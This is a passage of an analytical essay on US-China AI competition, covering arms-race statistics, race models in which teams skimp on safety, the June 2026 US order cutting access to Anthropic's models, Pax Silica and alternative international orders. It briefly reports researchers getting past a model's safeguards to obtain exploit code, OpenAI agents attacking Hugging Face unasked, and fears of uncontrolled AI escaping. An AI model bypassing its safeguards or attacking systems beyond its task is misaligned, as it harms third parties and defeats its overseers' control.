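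Paul Diehl (1983), in an article also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to repeat Wallace's study with great-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He measured arms races differently, and only 12 of his 86 disputes became wars, compared with 26 in Wallace's study. War followed 3 of the 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 of the 73 without one. If arms races made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 30% of the time.

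Diehl's result shows that Wallace's was fragile, but it doesn't show that arms races are harmless. It includes only 13 races, and if two more of them had ended in war, the difference would have been statistically significant.

Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined the competing measures and lists of disputes to see whether the choice between them explained the disagreement. Disputes were more likely to become wars after a build-up, whichever measure and list she used. Taking out the contested pairs from the world wars changed little. In one of her larger tests, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race led to war, compared with about six expected if arms races had made no difference.

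Miller's own test uses more recent data on 2,324 confrontations between long-standing rivals. He counted only build-ups that began before the confrontation and were still going on, and defined a war as a confrontation that killed at least 1,000 people. He describes his measure of build-ups as unfinished and warns against using it uncritically.

| Study | War after an arms race | War without one |
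|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In the studies other than Wallace's, about a fifth to a quarter of disputes became wars when the two sides had been arming, two to three times the rate for other disputes. Most arms races in these data did not lead to war, and in Miller's data nine in ten wars began without an arms race. The percentages describe disputes that had already begun, so they do not give the chance that any given arms race will end in war.

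Nuclear weapons are another reason not to apply these rates to China and the United States. In a 1998 study that considered build-ups alongside other causes of war, Sample found that disputes were less likely to escalate where nuclear weapons were present. The results may not extend to weaker countries either, because nearly all the earlier research covered great powers, as Sample notes in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002).

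### What the counts can't separate

All these studies begin with disputes, which creates a selection problem. If an arms race deters a dispute, that case never enters the data. Suppose that 100 pairs of states arm against each other and 100 pairs don't. The pairs that arm deter each other so well that they have only 10 disputes, three of which become wars. The other pairs have 50 disputes, five of which become wars. A researcher who looks only at disputes will find that 30% lead to war after an arms race and 10% otherwise, although the states that armed fought fewer wars.

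In "Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles" (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison started from a list of rival states and looked for arms races between them, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals that were arming had more disputes and more wars. This is the best statistical evidence against the idea that build-ups usually keep the peace by discouraging challenges, but it is an average, and some build-ups may still have deterred an attack.

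A harder problem is that hostility may cause both the arming and the war. Suppose that 30% of disputes between bitter enemies become wars and 5% of other disputes do, and that arms make no difference to either rate. If bitter enemies account for 80% of the disputes with an arms race but only 20% of those without one, then 25% of disputes with an arms race will end in war, compared with 10% of those without. These resulting rates are close to the real ones, so a researcher could get results much like Sample's even if arms races had no effect on the risk of war.

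Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* by calling for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Comparing rivals only with other rivals, as Gibler and his co-authors did and Miller does, removes part of the problem. But some rivals are more hostile than others, and a government that expects a war will arm for it. Historians can sometimes learn from a government's papers whether it expected war before it began arming, but this can't be determined from spending figures alone.

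These data would also capture an AI race poorly. The researchers measured military budgets, but advanced AI is funded mostly by private companies that sell it to civilians. A country could therefore gain a dangerous lead without an unusual increase in its defence spending.

### How people read a rival's moves

The security dilemma depends on what people infer from a rival's behaviour, which researchers can test with experiments. For "Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma" (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. Respondents in both countries made the judgements the theory predicts, and the pattern was stronger among the Chinese respondents.

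They also tested the common advice to see the situation through a rival's eyes. Doing so changed which policies respondents preferred, often towards escalation. People who already believe the other side is hostile may picture that hostility more vividly when they imagine its point of view. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of behavioural research on American and Chinese judgement, also sees risks in relying on perspective taking to correct misperceptions. By contrast, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed when it appeared, reanalyses survey data from the two countries and reports that perspective taking reduced support for escalation, while nationalism consistently predicted more support for it.

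Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, asked whether the conditions that theorists find reassuring also reassure the public. They surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Some respondents first read material about one of four things:

- the difference between offensive and defensive weapons
- economic ties between the two countries
- nuclear weapons
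- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's

None of these arguments easily reduced respondents' sense of threat. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to calm a rival by explaining that a data centre is for peaceful use. But respondents only read an argument, and inspectors who had visited the data centre might be more persuasive.

Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and concluded that scholars had exaggerated the difference between them. The public's reactions may therefore be a better guide to those of leaders than one would expect. In three large experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish policies. In a fourth, published in 2025, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received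 new information. If governments behave the same way, a reassuring message that comes after a bad first impression may have little effect.

### Races in which caution costs time

Some mathematical models examine a different danger, that competitors will skip safety precautions to finish first. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus caution, wins. The winner's caution level is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone gets nothing.

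The result depends on "enmity", the paper's term for how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's level of caution equals its lead divided by the enmity between them. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would benefit from being less careful itself in order to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's caution is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.5, the leader's caution doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

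Their more surprising result is that information can raise the chance of disaster. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams whose skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about its position in the race must choose a moderate level of caution that suits most races. Teams that learn they are almost level become reckless, and with a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 95%. A known lead of 0.8 would reduce it to 20%. But close races are more common than races with leads that large, so on average the teams are better off not knowing their positions.

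In "Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races", Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined this result more generally by allowing the team with the lower score some chance of winning. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. They also found that openness can make a race safer or more dangerous, because competitors may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners.

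The race models partly support the argument that a wide lead leaves time for caution, as long as both sides know about the lead. They also show how rhetoric could cancel that benefit. Telling governments that the loser will be at the winner's mercy raises the enmity between them, and telling them that they are "neck and neck", as the US-China Commission did in 2024, encourages them to think the race is close. But a wide lead looks safer in these models than it might be in practice, because the competitors can only hurry. They can't bomb each other's data centres, steal each other's AI models or sign a treaty.

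### Words, weapons and the value of superiority

The statistical studies can't show whether claims of dominance cause wars, because they use data only on spending and fighting. A government that boasted about its weapons and one that said nothing would look the same in the data. The race models are more relevant, since enmity and the closeness of a race depend partly on belief, but nobody fitted the models to the behaviour of real governments.

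Experiments provide some direct evidence that statements matter. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon asked members of the Israeli parliament to judge how determined a foreign state was. The legislators judged it more determined when it spent money on military preparations or when its leader made public threats that would be hard to take back. The size of these effects varied with each legislator's general outlook on foreign policy. The results fit the argument that statements carry weight when leaders have something to lose by making them. But claims of AI dominance differ from threats because they concern what a state will one day be able to do rather than what it is willing to do. A president who says his country is winning in AI faces few consequences if he turns out to be wrong ten years later.

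Jervis came closest to the question in 1978, when Americans were arguing about whether it mattered that the Soviet Union was building more missiles than it needed for retaliation. He thought the extra missiles were militarily almost useless but could bring political gains if people believed they gave an advantage, because states that think they are superior stand firm in a crisis and those that think they are inferior back down. He also thought that allies and neutral countries, and to a lesser extent the Soviets, took their ideas about nuclear superiority largely from what Americans said about it, so American officials who kept warning about the Soviet lead were adding to its political effect.

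If the same is true of AI, American claims of a decisive lead might win concessions that the technology alone would not. They would also give China a better bargaining position if it ever took the lead. Jervis suggested that the state with fewer missiles could defend itself against such pressure, with almost no resources, by insisting that the difference was meaningless. If its rival thought it was sincere, the rival could no longer expect it to back down. China could say the same about American AI, but it would be convincing only while China's leaders still trusted their ability to retaliate.

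## Whether an order built on an AI lead could hold

Winning a concession in one crisis is much easier than maintaining an international order for decades. Amodei's entente strategy and similar proposals would use an AI lead to set lasting terms for other states. They depend on at least five assumptions:

1. The leading country stays democratic and uses its power with restraint.
2. Its allies stay in the coalition.
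3. The states outside the coalition accept its terms.
4. The leader can control its own AI.
5. It can spend part of its lead on safety without losing the lead.

Countries that won major wars have faced similar problems with restraint, allies and excluded states. Controlling the AI is a new problem, and so is having to use up a lead of months in order to be cautious.

### How a strong state makes its promises believable

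The political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, argues that the winner of a great war can dominate other states, withdraw, or build an order that they will accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither exploit nor abandon them.

Ikenberry's answer is *strategic restraint*. The leading state joins institutions that limit how it may use its power. In return, weaker states commit to rules that suit the leader and may outlast its advantage. Similarly, the losing party in an election accepts defeat because the constitution limits what the winners can do and lets the losers try again. Ikenberry calls this limiting the "returns to power".

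After 1945 the United States helped create the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Its allies could watch Americans argue about policy in public and could lobby them to change it. Ikenberry thinks this openness helps democracies bind themselves more credibly. Britain's attempt at a general security guarantee failed after 1815, mainly because governments such as Tsar Alexander's couldn't make binding commitments. But an institutional settlement also failed in 1919, when the leading Western powers were democracies. Ikenberry blames Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and American mistakes.

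In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises Ikenberry's book but is sceptical of its central idea of "binding institutions". One reason for doubt is that a state strong enough to create an institution may also be strong enough to ignore it. When Ikenberry was writing, around 2000, his best evidence was that America's alliances had survived the end of the Soviet threat, but by 2026 the allies had reason to doubt America's commitment to NATO.

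If Ikenberry is right, an order built on a decisive AI lead would be hard to sustain. Roland (2003), in a review, quotes his view that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". A decisive strategic advantage would bring extremely high returns to power. Countries without it could not expect their losses to be limited or temporary unless something stopped the leader from using its advantage.

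### The June 2026 order

America's allies soon learned how quickly the US government could withdraw access to AI. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefence partners. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

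In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got round Fable's safeguards and made it identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

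On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

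The government's motives are unclear. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, describes the order as an escalation of an existing dispute over military and intelligence use of Anthropic's models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that officials may have wanted to block Fable for everyone, Americans included, and used export controls because they were available. If so, the allies weren't the target, but they would hardly be reassured to know that they could lose access because of a quarrel between Washington and an American company.

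The episode also tests the assumption that the leader will stay democratic and restrained. Ten days before the directive, Trump had issued an executive order that ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the export controls amounted to licensing. A sudden order without published reasons lacks the openness that Ikenberry says makes democracies believable. However, Anthropic disputed the order in public and had its models back within three weeks. Amodei does not think existing safeguards are enough, and The Decoder reports that he wants new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to protect Americans from their own government's use of AI.

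### What could bind a leader whose advantage is software

After 1945, the United States backed some of its promises to allies by stationing troops abroad. To abandon West Germany, Washington would have had to bring home a large army, which would have taken months and caused widespread alarm. A promise of access to AI models that run in American data centres is easier to break, because Washington can cut off access by sending a letter.

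A leader that wanted to reassure its allies could bind itself in several ways:

- **Copies.** It could give allied governments their own copies of its best models to run at home. It could not take these back, which is why the promise would be believable. But the copies would be out of date within months, and each one would give spies another chance to steal the technology.
- **Shared keys.** It could require several governments to approve certain military uses. Britain and the United States had an arrangement like this for the American Thor missiles based in Britain from 1959, which neither could launch alone. With software, the allies would also have to know that the leader had no second copy without the lock.
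- **Law.** Congress could require notice, published reasons and a right of appeal before the government cut off an ally. A later Congress could repeal the law, but not in an afternoon.
- **Mutual dependence.** The leader could continue to rely on its allies for parts that it can't make itself. AI Frontiers points out that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. An ally that lost access to models could threaten to withhold machines or memory chips.

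Mutual dependence is the only one of these measures that already exists on a large scale. It restrains the leader through the threat of retaliation, so it is closer to a balance of power than to the institutions Ikenberry has in mind. None of the measures would do much to reassure China, which would get neither copies nor keys.

### Pax Silica and the price of depending on Washington

The closest thing to an actual American AI coalition is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Its first members signed a declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists them as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, previously sat on the commission that recommended a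 Manhattan Project for AGI.

Pax Silica includes the Emirates, Qatar and Kazakhstan, so it is not Amodei's coalition of democracies. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds that the initiative seems to choose members for what they can contribute and is more transactional than Biden's policies were. A Carnegie Endowment study of India's membership notes that some observers have called it a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

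Washington also wants other countries to buy American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an export programme in which groups of companies sell chips, models and applications to foreign buyers as a package. The programme ties partners to American products, while Pax Silica secures the materials to make them. Neither prevented the June order. Thirteen days after it, with the controls still in force, the EU joined Pax Silica. The same day 35 countries signed a declaration that, in Helberg's words, governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also quotes him defending limits on advanced models by saying that Washington didn't want its friends to suffer cyberattacks.

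By November Pax Silica had 26 signatories, but only ten of them, including the United States, signed that month's San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The ten agreed to set up working groups and to treat the protection of sensitive technologies as a shared task. According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, they also promised stronger safeguards against theft and illicit transfers that could give someone a military advantage. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed the declaration, though the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

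The declaration is not binding. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* reports that within days of signing it, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China, and Singapore's prime minister talked to Chinese leaders about AI in health care and manufacturing. These contacts don't break any promise, but they suggest partners want to secure their supplies without choosing a side.

The risk of being cut off makes American AI less attractive to foreign buyers. A foreign ministry might value an American model at 100 a year and the best alternative at 70. If a sudden cut-off would leave it 200 worse off, it should buy the American model only when it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 15%. If the alternative were worth only 40, it could accept a risk of up to 30%. A wide lead therefore lets Washington treat its partners worse before they leave, but if the lead is only a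 few months, one abrupt restriction may persuade them to switch.

### How middle powers have tried to depend on America less

France reacted fastest. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from the French company Mistral. He said France could not rely on the "goodwill of certain partners" and that the French company ChapsVision would replace Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir replied that the contract it had renewed for several years in late 2025 remained in force, according to Bergen and Nussbaum in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*.

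Before the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had proposed a coalition of middle powers. Canada, Britain and other European countries, Japan and South Korea would share computing power and use their companies' place in the supply chain as leverage. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had recently bought the struggling German developer Aleph Alpha, and the companies presented the deal as a kind of alliance between Canada and Germany. After the order, Cohere reported a surge of interest from customers. Cohere benefits from reporting such a surge, and it is hard to say how much of the interest will last.

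Others tried to get better terms from Washington. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that at the G7 summit in Évian, President Macron discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best models. An Emirati official told Axios that partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed. The EU kept negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos but insisted that its own laws were not negotiable. When the controls ended, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

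None of these countries is close to independence. According to AI Frontiers, Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's entire defence budget, and still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic. Europe has meanwhile scaled down its plans for large AI data centres. The article suggests that middle powers could gain more by hosting computing power that American companies need. Anthropic was so short of computing power that in May it agreed to pay xAI, a direct competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. If a country hosted an important part of Anthropic's computing, cutting that country off in the future could hurt the United States too.

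The coalition has so far grown even when Washington treated its members badly. But members sacrifice little by signing a supply-chain declaration. Under the entente strategy, they would have to give up Chinese customers and perhaps face Chinese retaliation for years. Their behaviour in 2026 gives little reason to expect that they would do this in return for access that a single letter can end.

### Would the excluded states accept the terms?

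Ikenberry offers some historical support for Amodei's hope that hostile states would eventually accept the coalition's terms. He argues that Soviet leaders let a united Germany stay in NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If so, a powerful coalition can reassure a declining rival.

Russia's conduct since the Soviet collapse suggests that a state may accept terms while it is weak and fight them after it recovers. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, then launched a much larger invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It had kept its nuclear weapons throughout the collapse, so it never had to trust Western restraint alone. A coalition with a truly decisive advantage would be asking China to accept a weaker position without that protection.

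Excluded states can also join other organisations. China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 members, and it soon had 37, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. Kazakhstan belongs to both this organisation and Pax Silica. The Standard also cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. A coalition that needs these minerals can hardly isolate China, at least until it has built its own refineries.

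### Tegmark's objection

All this assumes that the leader would control the technology that gave it the lead. In *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay, Max Tegmark argues that it probably wouldn't. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an unchecked race to build AGI.

In an ordinary arms race, he writes, the winner is better off than the loser. He thinks a race to AGI would be a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either one finishes, because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it or give it reliably good goals. If the United States scales up as fast as it can, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety to stay ahead, so it will make no difference whose AI escapes first.

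Tegmark complained that companies mostly train models not to say harmful things, which does not show what the models would do with more freedom. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, programming tools and other software, and thought research on controlling such combinations was still primitive. Incidents in 2026 make that concern more credible. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked, and Anthropic had similar, less severe incidents. These failures were limited and don't prove that nobody could control a superintelligence, but they show that leading companies could not reliably control much weaker systems.

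People who favour a lead reply that it would give the leader time to be careful. Whether it would give enough time depends on how much longer it takes to make AGI safe than to build it. If the extra work takes four months, a country seven months ahead can do it and still finish first. If it takes five years, a seven-month lead is nearly useless, and so is the two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for. Tegmark thinks waiting another couple of decades for AGI would be worthwhile.

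The two sides also disagree about which outcome to fear most. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of losing control of AI, while holding back carries a 50% chance of permanent world domination by an authoritarian state. Even if racing eliminated the danger of authoritarian rule, it would be the better choice only for someone who thought such rule was more than 40% as bad as losing control. Tegmark says little about the danger of authoritarian rule. Amodei takes both dangers seriously, but his strategy depends on the leader keeping control of AI.

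### A lead is hard to spend and keep

The entente strategy relies on a wide lead to impress rivals and make membership attractive. Even if the leader has enough time to make its AI safe, testing will use up some of that lead. If the leader spends most of it on testing while its rival keeps developing its own AI, the leader's AI may be safer, but the rival will have less reason to accept its terms and its allies will have less to gain by staying.

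The conflict would ease if a slowdown by American companies also slowed China, by giving it less to learn from them. It would also ease if the leader needed a large lead only briefly, for example while it negotiated an agreement. But an order meant to last can't depend on an advantage that the leader is using up, unless institutions or agreements replace that advantage before it runs out.

Caution also strains the coalition. A government that withholds a dangerous model during testing must also withhold it from allies, or trust their security as much as its own. In June the United States kept allies from using a model because of a bypass of its safeguards that, according to Anthropic, revealed only capabilities that weaker models also had. If future models are really dangerous, longer restrictions may be justified, and allies will be even less sure they can depend on American AI.

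### Three alternatives

Other designs for an international order need different things to go right.

| | Order built on a lead | Mutual restraint with verification | Shared programme | Balanced capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint by the strongest | Essential | Less important, because nobody gets far ahead | Essential for whoever runs the programme | Rivals enforce it |
| Unity | Allies must stay | Every country able to build dangerous AI must take part | Members must not leave with the technology | Less important, because alliances can shift |
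| Consent of outsiders | Rivals must give way | The main rivals agree, but may coerce smaller states | Outsiders must not build their own | Few countries have to give way |
| Control of AI | The leader needs it | Countries hold back until they have it | The programme needs it | Every major power needs it |
| Time for caution | As long as the lead lasts | Plenty, if nobody cheats | Plenty, if nobody competes | Little |

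Tegmark proposes mutual restraint. Countries would develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes, and hold back AGI until developers can prove it safe. Regulators already require numerical evidence of safety for other technologies, and he cites jet engines, which have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards for AI out of self-interest, then coordinate them and press other countries to follow.

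Comparing AI with engines leaves out the rivalry between countries. A government that believes AI can give a decisive advantage would fear domination by a neighbour that approves it sooner, a risk that doesn't arise with a new engine. Restraint therefore needs inspections as well as national standards. Its main weakness is that countries could cheat in secret. Inspectors can count chips and look for large data centres, but they would find it much harder to notice a new method that let a project succeed with far fewer chips.

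Rival countries could instead build the most advanced AI together, so that none of them had it alone. China, Russia, the United States, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea are already partners in ITER, an expensive experimental fusion reactor in France. Its planners once hoped to start it in 2016, but engineers are still building it. A similar delay to a shared AGI project might be acceptable if nobody else was trying to build AGI.

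The greater difficulty is that a member could leave with a copy of the AI. A few engineers might be able to take the model with them, whereas a country that quits ITER can't take the reactor. If the partnership broke up, several hostile governments could have the same dangerous system. While it lasted, the programme would also concentrate great power in its governing body. The members would have to decide who could use the AI and whether any of them had a veto, an issue that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan.

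The major powers could stay close enough in AI capability that none could dictate to the others. Threats of sabotage, as in mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), are one way to enforce such a balance, and a coalition of middle powers might add a third centre of power. This arrangement requires the least trust. It also suits countries like France and Canada, which don't want to depend entirely on either Washington or Beijing.

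The main weakness of a balance among several AI powers is safety. In mathematical models of AI races, competitors are most reckless when they are almost level and know it. Every power also has to control its own AI. If three powers each have an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all three succeed is only about 73%. Because a small technical advance could upset the balance without outsiders noticing, each power would also have reason to suspect the others of pulling ahead.

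A country with a lead could also use it to bargain for one of these alternatives. In Ikenberry's theory, a large advantage makes a state better able to offer limits on its own power in exchange for a lasting order. But he also notes that a weaker state which expects the leader to decline may prefer to wait for a better deal. China, only months behind and hoping to catch up, could reason that way. It might be more likely to agree if the United States acted first, for example by opening some of its own data centres to inspectors before asking China to do the same. The United States would give up some secrecy, but it could stop if China refused.
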